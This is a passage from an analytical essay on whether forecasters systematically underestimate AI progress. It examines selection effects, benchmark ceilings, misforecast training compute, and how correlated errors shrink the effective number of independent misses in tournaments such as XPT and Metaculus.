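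AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that published forecasts can skew early. If ten people write books about 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and those who expect it later may not. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere quotes a review by the writer Dan Luu, who found that poor predictors often advertised their few correct predictions to sell the next batch.

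A collection of surprising events and a collection of bold claims from the same period can suggest opposite forecaster biases. Fixing the list of questions in advance removes this effect, provided the scorer reports every question.

### Questions about unsolved tests

Question writers also influence the result by choosing which tests to ask about. They tend to pick tests with low scores that many teams are working on, since solved or abandoned tests make dull questions. This need not mislead a forecaster who knows that the test is active. But it limits what we can infer from the misses, because scores on tests that attract effort may rise faster than AI improves in general.

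Questions written after the fact can be skewed further toward events that happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined question sets that researchers had generated from old news reports. News reports cover things that happened far more often than things that didn't, and some questions were so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. A set of AI questions built from headlines would contain too many breakthroughs, and forecasters would seem to have given them too little probability. Fixing the list in advance removes this problem but not the preference for active tests, which is built into the list.

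The limits of the scale can also create an apparent bias, because the record score on a test can't exceed 100% and normally can't fall. On a hypothetical new test with a record of 5%, a forecaster might correctly give a 60% chance of reaching 10%, a 20% chance of reaching 20% and a 20% chance of reaching 50%. The median is 10% and the average outcome is 20%, so the signed error (outcome minus median) averages +10 points even though the forecaster is unbiased. On a nearly solved test the skew reverses, because the outcome can exceed a median of 95% by at most 5 points but can fall short of it by much more.

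Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The survey covered five tests, in research engineering (RE-Bench), software repair (SWE-Bench Verified), computer security (Cybench), everyday computer use (OSWorld) and advanced mathematics (FrontierMath). The table uses Epoch's updated starting scores where available. The last two columns show the largest possible error in each direction, assuming that record scores never fall.

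| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Largest slow error | Largest fast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | −0.49 | +0.72 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −16.3 | +12 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | −27 | +38 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | −35.5 | +40 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | −16 | +60 |

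The one clear overprediction came on the test with the least room above the forecast. The highest achievable score on that test was probably below 100% because some of its problems were faulty. Epoch estimated that 5 to 10% were faulty and doubted that this had kept scores down to 80%, though a larger share would make it a better explanation. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, which Epoch calculated as the highest possible, so the result was certain to fall below their forecasts and make progress look slower than they predicted.

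A test's ceiling makes underprediction harder to see, while its floor can make forecasts look too low even when they aren't biased. A fixed list of tests still has both limits, so the percentile check is the better safeguard. On the test that started at 5%, a calibrated forecaster would have assigned the right probability to a jump to 50%, and over many such questions, jumps would happen as often as the forecaster predicted.

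### Choosing the group, threshold or date afterwards

Even with a fixed list of cases, someone has to decide whose forecasts to score, what counts as success and when to stop. Each choice can raise or lower the estimated bias, and a person who makes it after seeing the outcomes can pick the direction.

The choice of group can greatly affect the apparent bias. Sempere notes that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, was relatively bullish about transformative AI, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked were more bearish. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that, in one collection of predictions, people working on artificial general intelligence were about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. Someone arguing that forecasters expect AI progress to be too slow would cite the superforecasters of 2022, while someone arguing the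 opposite would cite company leaders.

The threshold for success can matter as much. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, who was grading the same survey, questioned three of the ten tasks that Levermore had marked as achieved. The commenter intended to reject speech transcription, and a member of AI Impacts had argued against sorting and Python code because the survey specified a particular kind of neural network. Rejecting all three lowers the count to seven, below the nine or so that the experts expected. Keeping them and adding high-school essays, which Alexander accepted, raises it to eleven.

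The size of a miss can also depend on the deadline. The 50.3% MATH result that Steinhardt's forecasters greatly underestimated came out in 2022 on the day their forecasts fell due, as he pointed out. With a deadline one day earlier, the miss would have been much smaller.

Choosing a subset of questions can also create an apparent bias. Metaculus objected to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were close to chance, saying that the claim relied on a small subset of its questions or on a premise it disputed. The finding that its tournament forecasters underestimated test scores also concerns a subset, one category out of four. If no category had any bias, the gap between the highest and lowest of four equally precise averages would still average about two standard errors. But Prieto's 95% intervals for test scores and computing did not overlap, which requires a gap of nearly four standard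 errors, so chance differences between categories are a poor explanation for the finding, at least if the questions within each category were independent.

Fixing the questions in advance does not prevent any of this unless the organisers also fix the forecaster groups, success criteria, scoring date and scoring method.

### Underprediction on lists fixed in advance

Several organisers fixed their questions beforehand, and their forecasters still underpredicted test scores. Steinhardt's contest asked for the best scores on four tests on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the first year's results landed in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. The questions asked for a score on a set date, so this result can't come from over-counting milestones that arrived early or from remembering surprises better. The skew of scores on an unsolved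 test can't explain it either, as long as the forecasters' distributions allowed for that skew.

All four tests belong in the count, though. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* describes MATH and MMLU, the two with the big surprises, as the most notable. The best MMLU score was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%. A video-recognition test came in 2.3 points above its forecast, and a test of image recognition under deliberate interference came in 3.8 points below. Three of the four scores beat their forecasts, but only two did so by a large margin.

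Open Philanthropy's tournament also set its questions in advance, and test scores again exceeded the crowd's forecasts. Most of those questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the excitement that followed explains little of the result. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the olympiad question is the most susceptible to the early-arrival effect. Dropping it raises superforecasters' average probability for the remaining AI results only from 9.7% to 12.2%, and domain experts' from 24.6% to 30%.

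These ways of selecting cases could explain much of the popular impression that forecasters always expect AI advances too late, but not the results from the fixed lists. Those results support a narrower claim, that forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated progress on tests of language and mathematics. The respondents who forecast 2025 were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. The earlier records also overlap, despite having separate organisers, because MATH and MMLU supplied the largest misses in Steinhardt's contest and two of the three remaining AI results in the 2022 tournament.

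## Why the misses came together

Large language models set the records on both MATH and MMLU that surprised forecasters. Forecasts that miss for the same reason count partly as one miss. The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly misses on different questions in the same round move together. At 0, knowing one miss doesn't help predict another, and at 1 all the misses in the round are the same. Four things could raise ρ for AI forecasts: growth in the computing that companies use to train models, methods that improve many abilities at once, forecasters sharing arguments, and questions that resolve at the same time.

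### What forecasters expected companies to spend

Companies train a language model in one very large computation, called a training run, and larger runs have generally produced models that do better on most tests. Someone who underestimates how fast these runs will grow will therefore tend to predict scores that are too low on many tests at once.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its 2022 tournament, the XPT, how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (2023) compared the answers with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing. The table also covers training efficiency, which improves when developers need less computing to reach the same performance.

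| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35m in 2024 | $60m in 2024 | $60m in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |
| Yearly gain in training efficiency | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch's are 80% intervals, while each group's range runs from its median 5th percentile to its median 95th. The experts also include specialists in other risks, because only five to seven AI specialists answered. Even so, both groups' ranges for spending growth lie entirely below Epoch's. At Epoch's rates, the cost of the largest run doubles every 1.1 to 2.4 years. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, calculated a doubling time of 8.4 years from the superforecasters' medians.

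Part of this gap comes from the long horizon. The groups' growth rates run from 2024 to 2050, and a forecaster may reasonably expect growth to slow over that time. But *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023) puts the two groups' forecasts for 2030 at about $100m to $180m, which implies growth of about 20% a year from their 2024 figures, still well below Epoch's lowest rate. Epoch's rates are extrapolations too, but the superforecasters' 2024 forecast had probably been exceeded already. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $50m in 2022, more than the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost two years later. They had no public figure for GPT-4's cost when the tournament closed in October 2022.

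### How much the spending error explains

If the largest run cost $50m in 2022 and spending then grew at Epoch's rates, the largest run of 2024 would have cost between $90m and $183m. The superforecasters' $35m would have been too low by a factor of 2.6 to 5.2. How much this error matters on a test depends on the overall pace of progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Epoch's estimate that effective computing, which combines the size of training runs with the efficiency of training, grew 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, a factor of 2.6 to 5.2 equals five to eight months of progress.

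The record scores on MATH and MMLU each rose by about 19 points between mid-2022 and mid-2023, so five to eight months of progress at that rate would add 8 to 13 points. That is 0.6 to 1 times the standard deviation implied by Steinhardt's MATH forecast. The superforecasters' implied misses on the two tests were +1.3 and +1.5 standard deviations, so the spending error could account for perhaps half of them. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the superforecasters worked out test scores from spending, and because a forecast two years ahead should have a wider spread than Steinhardt's one-year forecast, which would make 13 points a smaller share of the miss.

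The same error explains much less of the 2021 contest. Its forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach 52% by 2025, according to a footnote in Cotra and Piper, but it reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years early. Assuming they expected effective computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, as some published forecasts of the time did, the three-year miss equals a 47-fold difference in computing. Expecting spending to grow 10% in one year when it grew 91% accounts for a factor of only 1.7, about a seventh of the miss on a logarithmic scale. Even a perfect forecast of spending might not have helped much, because the researchers who built MATH had written that accuracy rose so slowly with model size that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

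Cotra's own work is another test, because she forecast spending far better than the tournament did. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated when companies could afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, she was close on both spending and chip prices. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure is 200%. That error accounts for about three quarters of her shortfall in effective computing, measured on a logarithmic scale. Better algorithms also raise many test scores at once, so the misses would be just as dependent on each other if algorithms caused them instead of spending.

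Hadshar also fed the tournament's answers into a model by Epoch that converts trends in spending and efficiency into a date for transformative AI. Epoch's inputs gave a 76% chance by 2070, and the superforecasters' inputs gave 53%. Asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75%. The definitions differ (the direct question required a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%), and the superforecasters would probably have rejected the model. Still, their forecasts of spending and efficiency account for less than a third of the gap between 76% and 3.75%.

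### Computing forecasts that erred the other way

If unexpected growth in computing pushed test scores above the forecasts, the same forecasters should also have underestimated computing. In the Metaculus tournament they overestimated it. But those questions included chip prices, which shortages had raised, and the power of supercomputers, which, as Prieto noted, mostly don't train AI. Neither quantity measures what the leading AI companies were spending on their largest training runs, so the result is weak evidence against the spending explanation. It does count against the broader claim that forecasters underestimated everything to do with computing.

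One crowd expected chip price-performance to improve too fast, while the XPT superforecasters expected it to improve too slowly. The superforecasters' median for performance per dollar in 2024 was about a sixth of what Epoch estimated the best chips already delivered in 2023, according to figures in Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023). Definitions may account for part of this gap, since the organisers asked for the retail price at release. Anyone who explains the test-score misses by errors about computing has to specify which part of computing the forecasters got wrong, and training spending is the best candidate.

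### One system, many scores

For most of the history of AI, a program that did well at one task was useless at others, but language models can do many different tasks. When researchers introduced MMLU in 2020, most models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, while OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% without having been designed for exams. The same general training, at a larger scale, later improved essay writing, programming and reading comprehension. Likewise, ChatGPT alone accounted for most of the tasks that arrived early in the 2022 survey.

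Reasoning models are a more recent example. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train them to work through a problem at length before answering. The models therefore use more computing when answering as well as in training. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey shows how one such model can shift several forecasts at once. Between the survey's launch and an update several weeks later, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-Bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Anyone who answered from the old figures had outdated baselines on both tests because of this one release.

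But RE-Bench, the test of research engineering, barely moved, from 0.60 to 0.61. A general method lifts some scores far more than others. The formula *b* + *s* + *u* leaves this out because it gives every question in a round the same shared surprise, *s*. It is more accurate to treat *s* as the average effect and include the unevenness in *u*. ρ is lower when the effect is more uneven.

The faster trend since 2024 may explain some later misses, including Cotra's. In March 2026, she judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative.

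### Shared arguments

XPT participants worked in teams that discussed each question in writing and summarised their arguments. On the cost of the largest training run, the teams wrote that costs had been stuck near $10m for several years, that the earlier growth could not last, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that language models were running short of training text. One team inferred from DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla. On training efficiency, another team argued that very high growth rates are hard to sustain and usually revert to the mean. Someone who believes that fast growth soon ends will apply that belief to spending, efficiency and test scores, and if the belief is wrong, all three forecasts will be too low.

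Forecasters' errors depend on their methods as well as their beliefs. Many XPT forecasters estimated the current cost of the largest training run and added a modest multiplier. Cotra assumed that the largest run of 2025 would cost $1bn, which she later considered less likely, and based later growth on what companies would be willing to pay for a transformative model. Hadshar thought the XPT figure was much too conservative and Cotra's $1bn somewhat too aggressive. These two careful forecasts of nearly the same quantity may therefore have missed in opposite directions, while people who shared a method missed in the same direction. Shared data can also make forecasters miss together. Some XPT forecasters used outdated chip prices and unknowingly predicted future prices above the current ones.

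Discussion also brought the superforecasters' estimates closer together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the spread of their estimates shrank during the tournament by 38% on the date of the first advanced AI, and by 42% on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The AI specialists' spread grew on both questions, but there were only five to nine of them, so one person could have caused the increase. A commenter on *Language models surprised us* pointed out that the experts' forecasts of training costs started far above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, moving further from what he believed was the truth. Another commenter suspected groupthink.

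ρ measures agreement among questions, not among forecasters. In the coin example, forecasters who confer are like friends who compare notes before phoning, so the number of callers overstates how many people independently saw the coin land. But the arguments forecasters share also raise ρ whenever one argument applies to many questions.

An argument that many forecasters share can belong to either *b* or *s*. If forecasters expect fast growth to end in round after round, that habit is a directional bias and belongs to *b*. The belief that Chinchilla's results would hold back the next generation of models belongs to *s*, because it came from one 2022 paper and its effect should disappear once those models arrive. The XPT rationales contain both kinds of argument, and a scorer who sees only the misses cannot tell them apart.

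### Shared deadlines

When many questions resolve on the same day, their outcomes all reflect the state of the field at that time. Several strong models released in the weeks before would benefit every score, but no score would benefit if the releases slipped by a month. Steinhardt's contest had one deadline a year for all its tests.

Even with a shared deadline, though, an accident of timing can affect only one forecast. Minerva's MATH result came out within a day of the deadline. According to Cotra and Piper, the best published score before it was about 7%, and the Minerva paper mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. If Minerva had appeared in July, the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high compared with the published score, or about 7 points too low compared with the unpublished one. The MMLU record was set by a different model and would not have changed. So the luck of Minerva's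 timing belongs in *u*, although the rapid progress in language models that made Minerva possible belongs in *s*.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

How much evidence a set of misses provides depends on the correlation between forecast errors, not the correlation between test scores. People often confuse the two when they argue that misses on different tests must count as one because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

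The correlation between two tests' scores can be very different from ρ, the correlation between forecast errors on them, as an invented example shows. Suppose five models, released a year apart, improve by a common 20 points a year on both tests, and each score also departs from this path by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The two tests' scores will have a correlation of about 0.97 across the five models, because the early models are poor at both and the late ones good at both. A forecaster who knows the trend predicts another 20 points on each test. If the common gain is exactly 20 points every year, the errors are just the random departures, and ρ is zero. If the common gain varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, ρ is 0.5, and if it varies by 10 points, ρ is 0.8. The correlation between the scores hardly changes across these cases. Only the unexpected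 part of the common progress adds to the forecaster's errors.

A forecaster may misjudge the results of two tests in the same direction by applying one mistaken rule to both, even if the tests measure unrelated abilities and scores on one don't predict scores on the other.

The evidence on scores suggests a common factor, one underlying quantity that raises or lowers performance on many tests. Epoch AI says in its 2026 analysis that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with scores on three tests closer to AI research and coding, "perhaps because they capture the same latent 'capability' factor". Epoch AI gives no correlation coefficient, and its wording is tentative. Even if the factor is real and strong, it describes how models perform, not how forecasters make predictions.

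The forecasts for 2025 on those same five tests were too low on some and too high on another, so the errors did not move together. Epoch found mostly test-specific reasons for the large misses. On Cybench, which tests computer security, many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny, and some did not extrapolate the existing trend. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents expected companies to optimise their models for a popular test and scores to climb quickly towards saturation. Epoch was puzzled that the scores didn't. Other forecasts by the same people also missed in different directions. Respondents put a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did, and they underestimated revenue while overestimating public concern. Cotra reports a similar split in her own forecasts for 2025,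 with test scores somewhat lower than she expected and revenue much higher.

The 2016 survey and the Metaculus tournament also produced errors in both directions. The XPT is the main exception, with all four AI outcomes above the forecasts.

These patterns suggest that ρ is moderate across AI questions in general and higher among tests of language models, but they aren't enough to estimate it. The 2025 results are what we would expect if ρ is low, but also if ρ is high and the shared surprise happened to be small that year, since the errors would then look independent. Estimating ρ properly requires seeing how the average error changes over several rounds.

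### Two pairs of surprises

The 2022 results on MATH and MMLU had a lot in common. The same people forecast both in the same contest, with the same deadline. Large language models set both records, and Dan Hendrycks was the lead author of both tests. But different models held the two records, and one of them, Minerva, had special training in mathematics. A forecaster surprised by one result had good reason to expect a surprise on the other.

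AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the arrival of GPT-3 in 2020 had much less in common than MATH and MMLU, so they are much closer to two separate pieces of evidence. DeepMind built AlphaGo to play one game with exact rules, and it improved by playing against itself. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in ordinary text. Underestimating self-play in 2016 would not have led anyone to forecast a language model's exam results too low. The two events were also four years apart, so any forecasts of them would have come from different rounds, and forecasters would have had time to learn from the first miss.

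We can't score the more informative pair, Go and GPT-3, because no scored forecast of ordinary Go predates the match and none of the scored records includes a question about what GPT-3 itself would do. The 2016 survey comes closest to covering both fields, and its errors on games and language had opposite signs. That fits the view that surprises in the two fields are separate, though respondents had just watched AlphaGo win, which may have raised their expectations for games.

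Someone could object that even AlphaGo and GPT-3 have a common cause in the growth of computing. One XPT team put the training cost of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, in the same range as that of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. By an estimate that Hadshar cites, the cost of final training runs roughly tripled each year from 2009 to 2022, which would be a factor of about 90 between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who ignored this trend would have underestimated both systems.

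The objection is partly right, but a steady trend is unlikely to be a surprise. Growth in training runs picked up around 2010, and in 2018 a widely read OpenAI post drew attention to its speed. By 2020 forecasters could have included it, and their errors would share only the part of the growth that nobody expected. If forecasters ignored a visible trend in 2016 and were still ignoring it in 2020, the two misses are two examples of a lasting habit, which is the directional bias an observer is trying to detect. If growth sped up in a way no one could have predicted, a single surprise may have affected both rounds, and the two misses together count as less than two independent misses. Even then, the misses would share only one cause, whereas MATH and MMLU shared their forecasters, their deadline and the kind of system that set the records.

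## How many independent misses the record is worth

Four misses that share causes are stronger evidence than one miss but weaker evidence than four independent ones. How strong depends on the correlation between the errors, ρ. The superforecasters' four AI misses from the 2022 tournament are few enough to work through by hand.

### The four misses

The standardised misses were +1.3 on MATH, +1.5 on MMLU, +0.8 on QuALITY and +2.0 on the olympiad question, an average of +1.4. These figures assume that the Forecasting Research Institute's published probabilities are upper-tail probabilities, which the institute does not state. If they are instead the chances of landing in a band around the outcome, the +1.4 average has no basis, and the arithmetic below is correct but does not describe the tournament.

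For one test, MATH, it is possible to check roughly whether the probability forecasters gave the outcome is an upper-tail probability. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the domain experts' median forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, which implies a standard deviation of about 9 points. They gave the outcome a probability of 21.4%. If that is an upper-tail probability, the best score was about 87%. This is plausible, since another 19-point rise like the one in the year to June 2023 would have taken the record to 89%. But if 21.4% is the probability of a ten-point band around the score, the score was about 91%, which is nearly as plausible, so the upper-tail reading is possible but not established.

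The example also assumes an error correlation of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1 for each miss. The standard deviation is 1 if the superforecasters' stated ranges were neither too narrow nor too wide.

### The variance of an average

Suppose that each of n misses has variance σ² and that every pair of them has correlation ρ. The covariance of any pair is then ρσ². The variance of the sum is the n variances plus one covariance for each ordered pair, and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so it equals nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². The average is the sum divided by n, so we divide this variance by n²:

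variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For four independent misses with σ = 1, the variance is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.5, so an average of 1.4 is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Unbiased forecasters would miss by at least that much, in one direction or the other, about one time in 200. With ρ = 0.7, the bracket equals 3.1, the variance is 0.775 and the standard error is 0.88. The same average is then 1.6 standard errors from zero, and unbiased forecasters would miss by at least that much about one time in nine.

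Writing each miss as b + s + u gives the same result. Let the shared surprise s have variance ρ and the question-specific error u have variance 1 − ρ. The average of n misses is b + s plus the average of the u's, so its variance is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, which is 0.7 + 0.075 in the example. Asking more questions can reduce only the 0.075.

The correlations don't have to be equal, because only their total enters the variance. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) shows that the formula still holds if ρ stands for the average covariance divided by the average variance. Suppose the three language tests have correlations of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the olympiad question (assumed figures). The six pairs average 0.7, and the standard error is 0.88 as before. A plain average is then no longer the best summary, because the olympiad miss is more nearly independent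 evidence. The best weights would give it 46% instead of 25%, but this would lower the standard error only to 0.86 and put more weight on the question most exposed to the early-arrival effect.

If the stated ranges were too narrow, σ is above 1 and the evidence weakens further. With σ = 1.5 (assumed) and ρ = 0.7, the average is 1.1 standard errors from zero.

An ordinary t-test estimates the standard error from the scatter of the misses, and that estimate is far too small when the misses are correlated. A shared surprise moves all four misses together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so it adds nothing to the scatter. Here the misses have a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a standard error of 0.25 and puts the average 5.6 standard errors from zero. The more strongly the misses are correlated, the closer together they lie, and the more the t-test overstates the evidence of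 bias.

### Effective sample size

The average of m independent misses has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated average and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Four misses at ρ = 0.7 are worth 4/3.1, or about 1.3 independent ones. Twenty misses at ρ = 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, so at ρ = 0.5 any number of misses is worth at most two independent ones.

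| Error correlation | 4 misses | 20 misses | 100 misses | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 6.90 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.11 | 2.99 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The formula comes from survey sampling. In his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, Leslie Kish used the term "design effect" for the factor by which a sampling plan inflates the variance of an estimate. For people sampled in groups of n, the factor is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Suppose a pollster interviews 20 people on each of 50 streets, and neighbours' answers have a correlation ρ of 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so the 1,000 interviews are worth about 513 independent ones. If all 1,000 interviews were on one street, they would be worth fewer than 20. A forecast round corresponds to a street, and the 2022 tournament is only one round.

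Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied Kish's problem for someone who consults several experts. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give Clemen and Winkler's result in the form used here. A person who consults J experts with equal pairwise correlation ρ ends up as uncertain as one who consults J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent experts. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explained intuitively why one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

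Real experts' judgments can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. At that correlation, 13 forecasters are worth 1.6 independent ones. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The *Time* figure, at least, seems to describe the staff's estimates rather than their errors. Competent judges' estimates agree partly because they follow the same real changes, so the figure may overstate how correlated their errors were.

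### Four misses in the same direction

The sizes of the standardised misses depend on how one reads the institute's probabilities, so someone might prefer to use only their direction. All four outcomes beat the superforecasters' expectations. If the forecasters were unbiased and their errors independent, each outcome would have an even chance of landing above the median, and all four would do so one time in 16.

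Correlation makes such a run much more common. If b = 0 and the errors are normal with ρ = 0.5, s and u have equal variances, and the chance of four positive misses is exactly one in five. A miss is positive when its u is greater than −s, so all four are positive when −s is smaller than all four u's. Because −s and the four u's are five independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the smallest. By the same argument, unbiased forecasters would see ten results in a row above the median once in 11 rounds at this correlation, compared with about once in a thousand if the questions were unrelated.

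At the example's ρ of 0.7, unbiased forecasters have about a 27% chance of four positive misses and the same chance of four negative ones. All four results would therefore fall on the same side of their medians just over half the time.

### More forecasters on the same question

Having 169 participants in the tournament helps establish what the group believed. But each person's miss on MATH is the same outcome minus that person's forecast, so a thousand more participants would still leave only one outcome to compare with the group's belief.

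Diebold and colleagues estimated the correlation between different forecasters' errors on the same quantity in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of American economists that began in 1968. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts for the next quarter cut the mean squared error by 16% compared with using one forecaster, and averaging 15 cut it by about 18%. They concluded that 5 to 10 forecasters capture most of the gain from averaging.

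If AI forecasters resemble these economists and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 (an assumption), 5 people are worth 1.19 independent forecasters and 169 people are worth 1.25. This also fits Prieto's finding that accuracy in the Metaculus tournament did not depend on crowd size. At that correlation, going from 25 forecasters to 100 would reduce the mean squared error by less than 1%, which is too small a difference to detect with 69 questions.

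Extra forecasters are useful for comparing groups. When superforecasters and domain experts answer the same question, the difference between their errors equals the difference between their forecasts, whatever the outcome, and large groups let us estimate that difference precisely. So the tournament is good evidence that the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but much weaker evidence about how far off either group's forecasts will be next time.

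### Clustering the Metaculus questions

The gap between Prieto's category averages is the clearest evidence of opposite errors in different subjects. His 95% t-intervals and his regression both treat each question as independent evidence.

If the 69 questions were divided evenly among the four categories (an assumption), each had about 17. For two equally wide intervals based on 17 questions each not to overlap, the averages must be at least 4.2 standard errors apart, which is 3.0 standard errors of the difference between them. If errors within each category have a correlation of 0.2 (again assumed) and errors in different categories are unrelated, the design effect is 4.2, each interval doubles in width, and a gap of 3.0 standard errors becomes 1.5. A correlation of only 0.08 would reduce it to 2.0. The real gap between test scores and computing may be larger than this minimum, so the finding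 might hold despite a small correlation, but it would be much less secure than the p-values below 0.01 suggest.

Correlation across categories has the opposite effect, because a surprise that raised every outcome in the tournament by the same amount would cancel when we subtract one category's average from another's. Grouping questions by due date would therefore widen the interval around each category's average but might not weaken the comparison between categories. Causes that affect only one category can weaken it. High chip prices, for instance, made progress look slow on any question about performance per dollar that came due during the shortage, so several such questions may provide little more evidence than one. Language models could similarly have made progress look fast on questions about test scores.

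Clustering also weakens the test behind the tournament's level total. If all 69 questions were correlated with one another at just 0.1, they would give about as much information as nine independent questions, too few for the test to detect most biases of a realistic size.

Metaculus has since dealt with related questions in its contests between forecasting programs and people. *Metaculus Q4 AI benchmarking bots are closing the gap* describes giving less weight to groups of related questions and then running a t-test on the weighted questions. This is a sensible way to handle near-duplicates, such as three questions about one company's share price. However, someone has to judge which questions are related, and the method doesn't protect against a surprise that affects nearly every question in the same quarter.

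### Corrections with two or three clusters

Statisticians often use cluster-robust standard errors so they don't need to know ρ. The method adds up each question's deviation from the overall average within each cluster, then estimates the standard error from the size of those sums. If a shared surprise pushed a cluster's errors the same way, that cluster's sum is large and the estimated standard error grows. The method works well with 50 streets.

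The cluster-robust standard error fails when there is only one cluster. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the estimated standard error is zero and any nonzero average looks infinitely significant. The 2022 tournament is a single cluster, so treating it as one gives this result.

With two clusters of equal size, the summed deviations from the average in each cluster are always equal and opposite, so the estimate of uncertainty depends on one number. For normal errors, the average must then be 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, rather than the usual 1.96. With three clusters it must be 4.3 standard errors away. Some statistical programs apply 1.96 regardless, and an analyst who relied on them would declare unbiased forecasters biased about 30% of the time with two clusters and 19% of the time with three, even after the usual adjustment for the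 number of clusters. With the correct cutoffs, an analyst would rarely detect a real bias unless it were very large.

Tests that reshuffle the data have the same limit. One such test flips the sign of each cluster's average in every combination and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one. Two clusters allow four combinations, and the two in which both averages have the same sign are equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. With three clusters it is 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes six clusters, and the scored record covers perhaps three periods.

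A cluster correction assumes that clusters are independent. Defining clusters more narrowly, with one for each test or model family, produces more of them. But putting MATH and MMLU in separate clusters ignores the dependence between them, which the correction is meant to account for.

### How uncertain the correlation is

The alternative is to choose a value of ρ and use the formula. The four misses allow only a very rough estimate of ρ. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their variance around their own average should be about 1 − ρ. The observed variance is 0.25, which suggests a ρ of 0.75, close to the assumed 0.7. But independent misses would lie this close together about one time in seven, and a 95% interval for ρ runs from 0 to 0.92. The estimate is also off if the stated ranges were too narrow or too wide.

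Even long histories leave ρ uncertain. Diebold and colleagues had more than 200 quarters of data, and their estimates of ρ for inflation still had standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08. Their figures also concern different people forecasting one quantity, and there is no reason to expect the same correlation among different AI tests.

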